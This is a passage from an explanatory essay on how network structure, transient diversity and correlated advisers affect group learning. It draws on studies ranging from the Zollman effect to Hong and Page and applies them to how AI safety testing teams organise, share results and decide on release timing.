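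On complex problems, groups that copied the best performer did better in networks that spread information slowly. Copying the best performer spreads a solution quickly, so in a fast network the group converges before it has explored enough alternatives. Groups that copied the most common solution did better in fast networks. Their strategy spreads solutions more slowly and leaves time to explore, so they benefit from a network that spreads good solutions quickly. Copying the most common solution was also the better strategy on complex problems in every network tested.

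The people in this model never adopt a solution that scores lower than the one they have, unlike the simulated researchers who acted against their own beliefs to conform.

The result could reconcile the experiments. Players in the map game seem to have been much more likely to copy a solution that two or three neighbours shared than one that a single neighbour had found. Students in the virus task tended to adopt whatever had just succeeded. A series of data science competitions described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* also fits the pattern. Participants adopted only solutions that were better than their own, and the groups in slower networks did better in every trial, both on average and in the best solution they found. But Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that they don't know exactly what strategies the map players used. They proposed their explanation after the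 results were known, and to test it directly, researchers would have to tell volunteers how to copy and then vary the network.

Whether fewer connections help can also depend on how people use them. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) models groups of 16 people with different skills, who could either adopt a neighbour's solution or ask what the neighbour would try next in their position. A chain of people did better than a complete network when they only copied, but worse when they always asked for ideas. On complex problems, the best solution found by a complete network that only copied was worse than the best the same people would have found working alone.

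In the invented company from earlier, Ada copied Bram and Chloe's conclusion and stopped looking. If she had shown them the strange answer and asked what they would try next, the same connections might have helped her find the flaw.

### Networks of language models

Groups of AI agents now also work on shared problems, and their designers have to decide which agents see whose results. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated the map game with 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They ran 480 games under each set of instructions, using the same eight networks and 60 new landscapes.

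With ordinary instructions, the shape of the network made no detectable difference. Agents made 7,677 of their 7,680 opening moves at the exact centre of the map, so neighbours could learn nothing from one another in the first round. When the researchers added a sentence asking agents to make their first guess at random, payoffs rose by 9.44 points out of 100 and faster networks had a small advantage. The fastest and slowest networks differed by less than three points.

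For these agents, starting in different places mattered more than who was connected to whom. They also copied each other more than people did. The agents told to start at random chose a point close to a neighbour's previous one 86% of the time, compared with 54% for the human players, and their copying was less strongly associated with success. By the last round the network made no difference, because almost all the agents had gathered in the same area.

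He and colleagues tested one model with one basic prompt, and stronger models might try different ideas without being told to. Still, the result is a warning for companies that run many copies of one model as safety testers, because sixteen copies that begin with the same idea may explore little more than one would.

### Evidence from biomedical research

Experiments last about an hour and have right answers that the experimenter knows. Real research communities seldom have such a clear standard, but Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, found one for a narrow kind of claim. They collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene, and compared each with data from a large programme in which robots had tested thousands of compounds on human cells. A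 claim counted as replicated if the data showed an effect in the same direction.

Overall, 55.6% of the claims replicated, when random matching would have produced 50.3%. To study the communities behind the claims, the researchers narrowed the sample to 2,493 claims that several papers supported and for which the robots' results held across different conditions. They then measured two features of the authors:

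- *Centralisation* is high when a few people wrote many of the papers about a claim and everybody else wrote one.
- *Social independence* is high when the papers have few authors in common.

The odds that a claim replicated were 0.36 times as high at the most centralised end of the sample as at the least centralised end, and 6.31 times as high at the most independent end as at the least independent. For claims with many supporting papers, the statistical model predicted a probability of replication about 45% higher when the community was decentralised. A claim with many supporting papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim with only one.

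Papers with overlapping authors agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers with no authors in common. A reader who judged claims only by agreement would therefore have trusted the overlapping groups more, even though their claims were less likely to replicate.

In *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman questioned the causal reading. Outside laboratories may choose to work on findings that already look general. If so, independent teams would gather around claims likely to replicate anyway, and encouraging such teams might not make research more reliable.

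Evans replied that outside laboratories can't know in advance which claims are right, and that laboratories are more likely to hold back results that contradict their own earlier work. Danchev argued that if outsiders had merely passed over the weak claims, the original groups should have published some conflicting results about them, but they almost never did. Both points are reasonable, but outsiders can be drawn to a strong effect without knowing whether the claim is right, and strong effects are also more likely to show up in the robots' data. Danchev accepted that the findings show an association, not a cause.

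The study also provides only limited evidence about communication, because everyone in these communities could read the published papers, whoever wrote them. The differences were in who produced the evidence and how much their teams overlapped. The results therefore support having several independent teams check a claim, but they give no reason to keep those teams from seeing each other's results.

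In a second study, *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to ideas that stay within one circle. They followed 28,504 biomedical subfields through nearly 1.9 million papers. They measured how far each subfield's ideas had spread socially by the distance, in the network of coauthors, between the researchers who wrote its papers and those who cited them. They counted a subfield as collapsed if its citations, adjusted for general trends, fell over two years by enough to rank among the most extreme 0.5% of all changes.

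Subfields with social spread one standard deviation below average had 74% higher odds of collapse than those one standard deviation above average (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%). After 20 years, 77.5% of subfields in the lowest tenth for social spread had avoided a collapse, compared with 90.9% in the highest tenth. Collapse was also more common in subfields where elite scientists had written a larger share of the papers.

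One of their examples is the work of Piero Anversa, who reported that stem cells could regenerate damaged heart muscle. His group's 2002 paper received 55% of its citations within five years, and the circle of people citing it did not widen. Anversa also sat on the boards of leading journals and on grant review panels. Researchers outside his network later questioned the findings, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and a partner hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data.

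Anversa's case involved misconduct, but most collapses presumably do not. A topic can lose citations because somebody solved the problem or found a better method, so a collapse doesn't show that the ideas were wrong. The study also concerns ideas that received too much attention, whereas the Zollman effect concerns good ideas that researchers drop too soon. The nearest parallel in AI safety might be a reassuring test that one close circle of researchers designs, uses and cites.

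Kang (2024), in *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, found a related pattern in clinical trials. Across trials from 1,962 systematic reviews, results agreed more when the researchers were close to each other in the co-authorship network, and distant researchers were more likely to challenge a statistically significant result. This is a reason to have some checks done by people who have never worked with the original team, although close researchers may also agree because they study similar patients or use similar methods.

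### Whether questions about AI risk meet the conditions

In the bandit model, cutting links helps most when the group is small, each round produces little data, and the options are hard to tell apart. None of these studies measured how often questions about AI risk meet those conditions, so the answers below are judgements.

Narrow questions often involve few people. For example, only a handful of employees and perhaps one visiting team may be able to test an unreleased model for a particular danger. Broad questions, such as whether language models deceive their users, attract researchers from many companies, universities and institutes. A field that large should be fairly safe from the Zollman effect if its members have varied expectations. But if nearly all of them start with the same view, the field may have fewer committed optimists about a neglected idea than its size suggests.

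Data are plentiful for some dangers and almost absent for others. Ada needed only a few days to run 40 long sessions, and a larger team could automate thousands. The condition that data are scarce therefore mostly fails for behaviour that a tester can provoke on demand. It holds much better for dangers that develop over months of real use, or that would appear only in models nobody has built yet.

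The options are not close when a flaw is as obvious as the one Ada found, but they can be when a flaw is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, and ten teams test 1,000 conversations each. There is a 37% chance that no team sees it. In a complete network, every team would then have ten clean reports, including its own, and might reasonably move on. In a cycle, each team would have only three, and one of them might keep looking.

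But there is a 63% chance that at least one team sees the problem. One bad result is weak evidence in the bandit model, while a recorded case of dangerous behaviour can settle the matter at once. In a cycle, only two other teams would hear about such a case straight away. It therefore seems wise for AI testing teams to share every flaw they find immediately and widely. Clean results need more care, because teams may treat them as a reason to stop testing. Sharing the details of what each team tried would at least show which kinds of conversation nobody has tested.

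AI risk also differs from the model in its stakes. Someone who wrongly settles for a 50% success rate over 50.1% loses one success in every 1,000 trials, so the Zollman effect is strongest where a mistake does the least harm. An AI failure can be too rare to show up in testing and still do enormous harm. A modestly better chance of finding such a failure could justify a long delay, though it would not in the simulations.

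## Keeping disagreement alive long enough

Sparse networks can help a group because some members keep testing an option after others have given up on it. In 2010 Zollman called this benefit transient diversity. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* defines it as a process in which a community explores rival theories in parallel for long enough to identify the best one, and then converges on it.

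Suppose ten safety teams disagree about whether very long conversations make a model dangerous. Six run the standard short tests and four study long conversations. If the four continue until they either demonstrate the danger or search thoroughly without finding it, and all ten then accept the result, the diversity was transient. If the six dismiss even a recorded failure, the disagreement may become polarisation, in which stable camps permanently hold opposing beliefs even though they keep seeing each other's evidence.

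Transient diversity also differs from demographic variety, such as differences in gender or ethnicity. People from ten countries may all run the same test, and a manager can assign different tests to engineers who are very similar. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, distinguish the two but expect some connection, since people with different backgrounds may bring different assumptions to their work.

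### Why the idea holds up better than the advice to cut links

Smaldino and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, reviewed six families of models, including the bandit model, the virus-remedy game, and models of firms and of biological evolution. They argue that anything that keeps a group's solutions varied for longer will improve the solution it finally agrees on, though the group will take longer to agree.

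This claim holds across more models than the advice to use sparse networks, because sparse networks help only by preserving variety. If people already differ for another reason, such as caution about copying, extra links can spread good results without ending the search too soon. That would explain why fast networks did better in some of Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations and in the map game. Smaldino and colleagues describe an experiment by Shore and colleagues, similar to the map game, in which players who could see their neighbours' choices tended to avoid repeating them.

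The agreement between the six families of models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share several assumptions. In all of them, the problem is well specified and too hard for one person, everyone can agree which of two solutions is better, and everyone wants the same thing. The last two assumptions often fail when a company decides whether to release an AI model. Testers and managers may disagree about how to weigh a small chance of serious harm against lost sales. Some difference in standards may be harmless or even useful. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* reports that moderate differences in how scientists evaluate theories can improve results under certain conditions. But if people's interests conflict, more time may not bring them closer to agreement.

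### Stubborn beliefs and biased readers

Zollman tested stubbornness as an alternative to cutting links. He represented a researcher's belief about an option as a tally of imaginary past successes and failures. A researcher who starts with four of each and then sees 8 successes in 12 real trials raises her estimate of the success rate from 50% to 60%. One who starts with 50 of each raises it only to about 52%.

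When the tallies were small, seven people in a ring found the better option more often than seven people in a complete network. When the tallies could run to several thousand, the complete network did better. Stubborn people didn't abandon the better option after a little bad news, so they could safely hear everyone's results. Few links and stubbornness each preserved useful disagreement, but stubborn people in a ring often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as a failure.

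The arithmetic shows how the delay builds up. Suppose a researcher starts with 6,000 imaginary successes and 1,000 failures for option A, which really succeeds 49.9% of the time. She correctly believes that B succeeds 50% of the time. She will prefer A until n real trials bring her estimate for it below 50%:

(6,000 + 0.499n) / (7,000 + n) < 0.5, so n > 2,500,000

If everyone she hears from tests A 1,000 times a round, with typical luck, this takes about 357 rounds in a complete network of seven and 833 in a ring. It takes longer if some of them test B.

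Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, can have a similar effect. Gabriel and O’Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, simulated groups in which everyone receives everyone else's results but may ignore them. If a researcher's current beliefs give a set of results the probability λ, then

chance that she accepts the results = λ^t

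where t is the strength of her bias. With t at 0 she accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the results 56% of the time when t is 0.25 and 32% of the time when t is 0.5. She always accepts her own results.

As t rose from 0 to 0.75, groups settled on the better option more often, because people who favoured it needed more evidence against it before they gave it up. Groups also took longer to agree. Every unbiased group agreed within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased groups still hadn't agreed after 30,000.

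The level of bias that Gabriel and O'Connor call moderate is stronger than it sounds. Each set of results covers 1,000 trials, so any exact number of successes is improbable. A researcher who is certain that an option succeeds half the time gives exactly 500 successes a probability of about 2.5%. With t at 0.5, she ignores this result 84% of the time, even though it is the one she considers most likely, and she ignores a surprising 450 successes about 99% of the time. Part of the benefit may therefore come from researchers taking in less evidence of every kind, as they do in a sparse network. This probably does not explain the whole benefit, because bias also helped in an earlier version of the model, in which researchers considered only which option the results favoured.

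When Gabriel and O'Connor had simulated researchers reject sufficiently unlikely results, groups could polarise. Some researchers who preferred the worse option ignored all the data that might have changed their minds. In a different simulation, Zollman found that biased scientists could do better than unbiased ones. But relying on bias is also risky because small changes in the simulated scientists' social structure could make an excellent community abysmal.

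### Copying a better solution instead of the best one

Wu proposed a rule that never requires anyone to adopt a worse solution than their own. She simulated communities of 100 people working on a plan of 20 yes-or-no choices, where the value of each choice depends on several others. People who change one choice at a time can get stuck on such problems, because no single change improves their plan even though a very different plan would be better.

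Everyone tried small changes to their own plans, and from time to time looked at their contacts' plans instead. People in one community copied the best plan they saw, while people in the other picked at random among the plans that were better than their own. The community that copied the best was ahead early on, but the random pickers usually ended with better plans because they had developed several decent ones before they converged. The random pickers also stayed accurate as Wu added links, while the other community did worse. Their advantage was less reliable when people copied in every round, because they had little time to improve a plan before replacing it.

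When Wu mixed the two types in one community, everyone ended with the same plan, but those who copied the best got better results along the way than those who picked at random. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the random picking to others.

### Exploration as a public good

Testing an unpopular option has the same problem, because one researcher gives up successes to run the test and everybody can use the result. Suppose ten researchers believe that option A succeeds 50% of the time and option B 49%. Anyone who tries B 1,000 times instead of A expects to lose ten successes. If the information is worth three future successes to each of the ten researchers, the group gains 30 successes and loses ten. But the researcher who runs the test loses ten and gains only three, so she would rather somebody else did it.

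Economists call something a public good when people can benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes between groups that produce too little of a good because some members leave the work to others and groups that produce none at all. A bandit group that has given up on B is in the second position, because nobody is producing information about B for the others to use.

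Deliberate exploration, in which people sometimes test the option they think is worse, would solve the problem if enough of them did it. Kummerfeld and Zollman concluded from their simulations that scientists left to themselves can be inefficient, and that encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve the results. Groups whose members explore a lot can also share everything with less danger of getting stuck (see the previous section). But exploring means spending some time on options that really are worse.

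Wu and O'Connor describe a model in which a small group of researchers reads everyone's results but keeps its own private. The others have less evidence, so they spend longer exploring unpromising options. The secretive group learns from their work and reaches the truth more often than it would if everyone shared. An AI company that reads academic safety research but keeps its own tests secret might benefit in the same way.

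### Which methods real institutions could use

Wu and O'Connor consider which of these methods would be practical and ethical in real science, and they reject limiting communication as a general policy. Scientists want to share their work, and it is unclear how anyone would stop them, short of holding fewer conferences or slowing down journals. On an easy problem, withholding results would delay everyone for almost no benefit, and people working at the edge of a field often can't tell whether their problem is easy. Too little communication can also polarise a field. Limiting it breaks the norm that academic scientists share their findings, and the spread of knowledge depends on that norm.

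They make an exception for temporarily separating teams that are checking the same thing. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced images of a black hole, four teams worked in isolation with different methods and then met to compare their images. Because the teams could not copy each other's mistakes, the similarity of their images was better evidence that the images were right. Isolation served a different purpose here than in the bandit model, since all four teams were studying the same question and nobody was trying to keep an unpopular theory alive.

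Wu and O'Connor also advise against encouraging stubbornness or bias, because scientists who keep fighting a consensus may damage public trust and because such deep-seated traits are hard to adjust to the right level. They see more promise in funders, who can give most of their money to the leading approaches and set aside smaller amounts for the others. Funders can use long grants to protect laboratories that work on unpopular ideas, and pay researchers extra for the risk to their careers. When experts disagree about which proposals are promising, funders can hold a lottery among those that meet a basic standard, perhaps with better odds for the favourites.

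This seems the best of the methods for AI safety too, because a funder can keep a neglected line of research going without hiding results or asking anyone to reason badly. It still has drawbacks. Funding unpromising work takes money from promising work, and most unpopular ideas are unpopular for good reason. Laboratories with specialised equipment can't easily change direction, and doctors shouldn't give patients a treatment they believe is worse just to learn more about it. Public funders also control only part of the research. Wu and O'Connor, who note that businesses pay for 72% of research and development in the United States, would like companies to be required to share their findings, possibly after a period of secrecy that preserves the incentive to do the work.

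They also favour recruiting a wider range of researchers and promoting the work of those whose colleagues tend to ignore them. This has little downside, but paying somebody to run a particular neglected test is a more direct way to get it done.

### When scientists rely on the same AI tools

A funder that tries to support different approaches may achieve little if the researchers all follow the same software's advice. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated this danger in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. They use "epistemic monoculture" to mean a community whose members all investigate the world in the same way.

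Their communities have 100 research teams, each with a plan made up of 20 yes-or-no choices, as in Wu's model. An AI tool can advise on ten of these, such as how to analyse data. The other ten, such as how to involve patients, are outside its reach. Each team has the expertise to explore only 5, 10 or 15 of the choices by itself. In every round a team does one of three things:

- With a probability of 10% or 20%, it looks at its contacts and copies the most successful plan if that plan beats its own.
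- Otherwise it may ask the AI tool, which it does between 12.5% and 87.5% of the time, depending on the simulation.
- If it does neither, it tries changing one of the choices it understands.

The simplest tool recommends the ten computing choices of the most successful team in the whole community to everyone who asks. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of otherwise identical communities without AI.

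The researchers measured diversity by counting the choices on which two teams differed, averaging over all pairs, and adding up the averages over time. Uniform advice reduced this total by 25% on average. Whether the loss did any harm depended on how closely the two halves of the plan were connected. When at least 80% of the dependencies between choices stayed within one half or the other, low or moderate use of the tool improved the final plans. At 70% or less, the tool made little difference at best and did harm when teams used it heavily. For example, the leading team's way of analysing data may work well only with that team's patients, so other teams waste a round each time they ask for advice that doesn't suit them.

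Uniform advice produced early gains even in very capable communities, where each team could explore 15 choices. By the end, many of those gains had turned into losses because the teams had converged before exploring enough. A laboratory director who judged the tool by its first few months could easily overestimate its benefit.

Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two changes to the tool. In the first, the tool recommended the computing choices of a team picked at random from the top tenth. This preserved the benefits of uniform advice under heavier use when the two halves of the plan were independent. It did not help when they were closely connected, because the advice still ignored the other choices of the team receiving it. In the second, the tool examined a team's whole plan and recommended the single change to its computing choices that would improve the plan most. This personalised advice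 helped under a much wider range of conditions and, at lower rates of use, kept diversity about as high as it was without AI, or slightly higher.

How teams organised their own work also mattered. Personalised advice helped most when they focused their exploration on choices the tool could not advise on, and less when they focused on the computing choices, where they partly duplicated its work. This suggests that safety teams should spend more of their time on whatever their automated tests don't cover.

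The simulated tool is far simpler than a real AI system, and the personalised version has an unrealistic advantage because it has access to the exact benefit of each change. The model also understates the harm from bad advice. Its teams recognise a useless recommendation at once and lose only one round, while real scientists may follow a poor method for years. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the general warning about uniform advice than for any product that promises personalised advice.

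### When a release is due in weeks

Many of these methods work by slowing a group down in simulations that last hundreds or thousands of rounds. A company that plans to release a model in three weeks can't wait for stubborn testers to persuade each other. Gabriel and O'Connor accept that less stubbornness may be better for a group that needs a decent option soon, even if it makes the group less likely to find the best one.

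Dividing the work differently takes no extra time. In the six-person company, Ada could spend the three weeks on long conversations while Bram and Chloe run the standard tests. Ada could keep her interpretation to herself until the last few days, as the telescope teams did, but report any dangerous behaviour immediately. The company would have a third less capacity for standard testing.

Farid might also consider a delay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw of a kind nobody has looked for, and that releasing it with the flaw would do $100 million of harm. Two more weeks of unfamiliar tests would have a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and would cost $4 million in lost sales. The expected benefit is

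0.10 × 0.50 × $100 million = $5 million

so the delay is worthwhile, provided that the company would fix what it found. If the tests find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5.3%. Another two weeks, with the same chance of success, would then be worth about $2.6 million and still cost $4 million, so Farid should release the model.

These invented figures are much more precise than anything Farid would have, but they show what the company must gain from the delay. If Bram and Chloe spend the two weeks repeating the standard tests, the company pays the $4 million and learns almost nothing about the neglected danger. If most of the harm falls on outsiders and Farid counts only the company's share, he will release too early.

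Prolonged disagreement can be dangerous when a harmful product is already on sale. Wu and O'Connor point out that the tobacco industry paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. A regulator that waits for every expert to agree before restricting an AI model gives the company a reason to prolong the argument, while one that holds the model back until the experts agree gives a rival or committed opponent a reason to do the same.

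Research can continue after the deadline for a decision. In the bandit model, the group gets trapped because testing stops. Farid could release the AI model to a few customers while Ada continues her long conversations for three months, and promise to withdraw it if she finds something serious. This won't work if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, because it can't take them back. A delay before publication is therefore more valuable than the same delay before a limited release.

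## Why advisers who think alike add little

A leader who has to decide before the research is finished can still ask more people. Farid might average his advisers' estimates of how many of the first million users will run into the flaw in long conversations. Extra advisers help because one person's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, but errors offset each other much less if the advisers all tend to be wrong in the same direction.

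### What fifty similar advisers are worth

Let σ² be the variance of one adviser's error, which is the average squared error if overestimates and underestimates balance out over many questions. Let ρ be the correlation between any two advisers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average of n estimates comes from adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between advisers, then dividing by n²:

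variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

More advisers shrink the term (1 − ρ)/n, but they do nothing to ρ. With n independent advisers the variance would be σ²/n, so

number of independent advisers the group is worth = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Fifty advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are about as useful as two independent advisers (50 / 25.5), and even a million would be no more useful than two. Five advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are about as useful as three and a half independent ones (5 / 1.4).

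If a single adviser is typically wrong by 10,000 users, the average of the fifty is typically wrong by about 7,100 and the average of the five by about 5,300. Even if each of the five made errors a third larger, their average would still be about as accurate as that of the fifty. The formula also leaves out any constant bias. If every adviser always guesses 5,000 too low, their average will be 5,000 too low, however many advisers there are.

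Farid can't tell what ρ is from the advice alone, because fifty people who agree may share a mistake or may all be right. Measuring the correlation takes a long record of predictions with known outcomes, and few predictions about severe AI failures have them. So he has to judge the correlation from its likely causes, such as the same training, data, employer or, as in the simulations of AI advice, software.

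Similarity can be even more harmful when the task is to find a flaw, because only one person needs to find it. If five testers each have an independent 30% chance of finding it, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. If all five run the same test and so succeed or fail together, the chance is still 30%.

### Page's identity

The social scientist Scott Page popularised an equation that he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

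squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − spread of their estimates

The spread is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average. If three advisers estimate 10, 20 and 60 and the truth is 40, their average is 30, which is 10 too low. The table shows this case and what happens when a fourth adviser joins.

| Estimates | Average | Average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
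|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 60 | 30 | 567 | 467 | 100 |
| 10, 20, 60 and another 60 | 37.5 | 525 | 519 | 6 |
| 10, 20, 60 and 0 | 22.5 | 825 | 519 | 306 |

Although the equation holds for any set of numbers and subtracts variety, more variety doesn't always reduce the group's error. The two possible newcomers add the same amount of variety, but one nearly eliminates the group's error, while the other triples its squared error because he adds more error than variety. Farid can't use the equation to choose between them without already knowing the truth.

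The identity guarantees that the group's squared error is no larger than its members' average squared error, but not that the group beats its best member. Estimates of 10, 20 and 39 average 23, so Farid would do much better to listen only to the third adviser, if he knew which adviser was the most accurate. Page argues in *Making the Difference* that people with diverse tools can outperform people of high individual ability at prediction. The identity supports the claim that this can happen, but gives no reason to expect it of any particular group.

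### One source, several messengers

Advisers may also appear to confirm each other when they are all repeating one source. Bram tests a model and finds nothing wrong, which is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If Farid thought the two equally likely beforehand, he should now put the chance that it is safe at 75%. But Bram has also told Chloe and Dev, who each tell Farid that the model looks fine. If Farid mistakes the three reports for three separate tests, he multiplies the odds by three each time and arrives at 96%.

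This error is called double counting. Extra links can make it worse by delivering more copies of the same result. Farid can guard against it by asking each adviser how they know.

The linear pooling model shows how double counting can spread through a whole network. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' estimates. Under weak assumptions, they all end up with the same estimate. Zollman points out that people in this model count the same opinions again in every round and give too much weight to those with more connections.

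In the six-person company where Chloe links the testers to the managers, Ada estimates a failure rate of 30% from 12 failures in 40 long conversations. Everyone else starts with an estimate of zero. In each round, each person takes the average of their own estimate and their neighbours' estimates. After one round, Ada and Bram are at 10% and Chloe is at 6%. Ada then averages in Bram's and Chloe's figures as if they were new evidence, though both come entirely from her own result. Farid has reached only 1.5% after two rounds. Eventually all six settle on about 4%.

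Each person's influence on that final figure is proportional to their number of links plus one, so Ada has 3/22 of the total and Chloe has 5/22. If Chloe had run the same 40 conversations, the group would have settled on nearly 7% from identical evidence. Both figures are far too low, because the model counts five people's zeros as findings when none of the five had tried a long conversation. Farid would have been better off if the group had passed on the test results instead of estimates.

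### Equal networks and central people

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared two kinds of network using 1,040 online volunteers in groups of 40. The volunteers answered questions such as how many calories a meal contained or what percentage of a crowd wore hats. Twice, they saw their contacts' average answer and could revise their own. Everyone had four contacts in 13 of the groups, while the other 13 were stars, in which one person was linked to all the others and they were linked only to that person. If everyone in a star gives their neighbours the same weight, the pooling model predicts that the central person will eventually have as much influence as the other 39 combined.

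In the equal networks, the error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62, measured in standard deviations of the first answers, and 12 of the 13 groups improved. The error barely changed (0.69 to 0.68) in control groups, where people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. In the star networks, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's first answer lay in the direction of the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it lay in the other direction.

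The average answer in the equal networks improved because people with more accurate first answers tended to revise them less, which pulled the others towards them. If everyone had given the same weight to their own answer, the average would not have changed. The gain was small, and a later experiment with financial forecasts did not reproduce it, although individuals in that experiment did become more accurate.

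According to Zollman, the pooling model favours giving more connections to more reliable people, which would support putting a company's most reliable person in the centre. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, though, accuracy on one type of question hardly predicted accuracy on another, with average correlations below 0.05. Specialists working in their own field are probably more consistent than volunteers guessing calories, but a company that sends every kind of risk through one person needs that person to be reliable about all of them.

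Discussion also made the groups look more certain than they were. In the equal networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by over 40%, while the error of the average fell by only about 11%. A leader who saw only the final answers would probably read too much into the agreement. It is better to collect each adviser's estimate before and after they talk to each other, and keep both sets.

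In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that some concentration of influence helped when a few first estimates were far too high, but groups with equal influence did better when there were no such extremes. Suppose five people estimate 8, 9, 10, 12 and 200, and the truth is 10. Their average is 47.8. If one of them, chosen at random, gets an extra third of the influence, the result has a four in five chance of moving closer to 10. With estimates like these, though, a leader could take the median, which is 10, without giving anybody extra influence.

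### Hong and Page's case for variety

A different argument for variety concerns people who look for solutions together instead of averaging their estimates. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, compared problem-solvers picked at random with the best individual performers. Their theorem has four main premises:

1. The problem-solvers are competent. Wherever they start, they never finish with a worse solution.
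2. The problem is difficult. Nobody finds the best solution from every starting point.
3. Their approaches differ. At any solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can find an improvement.
4. One problem-solver has a higher average score than all the others.

The theorem compares two groups of the same size. One is drawn at random from the pool, and the same problem-solver can be drawn many times. The other consists of the top performers from a much larger random draw. If the groups are large enough, the random one will almost certainly contain every approach in the pool, so by the third premise it can't get stuck short of the best solution. The top performers will all be copies of the single best problem-solver, who by the second premise sometimes gets stuck, so the random group does better.

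Hong and Page also ran a simulation with much smaller groups. The possible solutions were 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12. One with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checked the point one ahead, then four, then eleven, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. The next problem-solver continued from there. Groups of ten random problem-solvers reached an average value of 94.5, compared with 92.6 for the ten best individual problem-solvers working together. The best tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

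The members of the random group were more varied and, individually, only slightly less able. In one typical run, the best problem-solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. A company choosing between expert security testers and random applicants would usually face a much bigger gap in ability.

### Thompson's objection and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She showed that the theorem is false as stated, because problem-solvers can move back and forth between two equally good solutions without reaching the best one. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value, but she considers that version trivial.

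To show why, she imagines six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die, with each throw picking one of them. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick all six. Ten thousand throws will pick the best one far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" will all be copies of that one. The premises already imply that all six together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails. Real job applicants aren't identical. Ten people painting a house would also divide up the walls, while ten copies of one algorithm would all paint the same wall.

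Thompson adds that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation, where there is very likely a point at which everyone gets stuck. She also argues that the random groups did well because they were random. When she built groups that scored as high as possible on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, they did worse than a typical random group.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reply that the simulation is the core of the argument, and that Page had already dealt with ties in a 2007 book. They repeated the simulation on 1,000 random circles with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. They also found a flaw in the measure Thompson used, which compares steps position by position and so treats 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different even though the steps are the same. When they built groups to cover as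 many different steps as possible, those groups clearly beat the random ones. Variety of method therefore explains the result better than randomness does.

In his 2007 book, Page advised employers to keep the theorem in mind when hiring. Thompson objects that it has no bearing on hiring, and she seems right, because the proof needs groups large enough to contain many copies of the same problem-solver. Grim and colleagues, who defend the simulation, warn against basing policies on it without evidence about real groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* goes further and concludes that the models give no reliable evidence of when variety beats ability. Hong and Page still show that picking the best individuals is not the right rule for every team. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson illustrates this modest point by contrast with a relay team, for which a track coach should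 pick the fastest runners.

### When expertise wins

The value of a solution on Hong and Page's circles is unrelated to the values of nearby solutions, and success on one circle doesn't predict success on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore argue that the top performers were more lucky than expert, since an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind.

They made the problems more regular by giving random values to only some of the points and drawing straight lines between them. Once the random points were more than about four steps apart on average, groups of the best performers did better than randomly chosen groups. At around the same level of regularity, those who did well on one problem began to do well on others too. But the best performers' groups had only a small advantage, about half a percent when the random points were six steps apart.

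Randomly chosen groups again beat groups of the best performers when there were more methods to choose from. With random points eight steps apart, the best performers won if the longest possible step was 12, but the random groups won if it was 24. Variety also helped more in larger groups, and when all members searched from the same point at once and the group adopted the best result. Groups that mixed top performers with random members often did better than groups with only one or the other.

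These results support hiring the best testers when a danger is familiar and has a few established tests, and hiring a mix of testers who think differently when a failure is new and people could look for it in many ways. Both conclusions assume that the group can recognise an improvement when somebody finds one. That assumption is reasonable for a flaw that a tester can demonstrate, but much less so for an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

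### Which kind of variety

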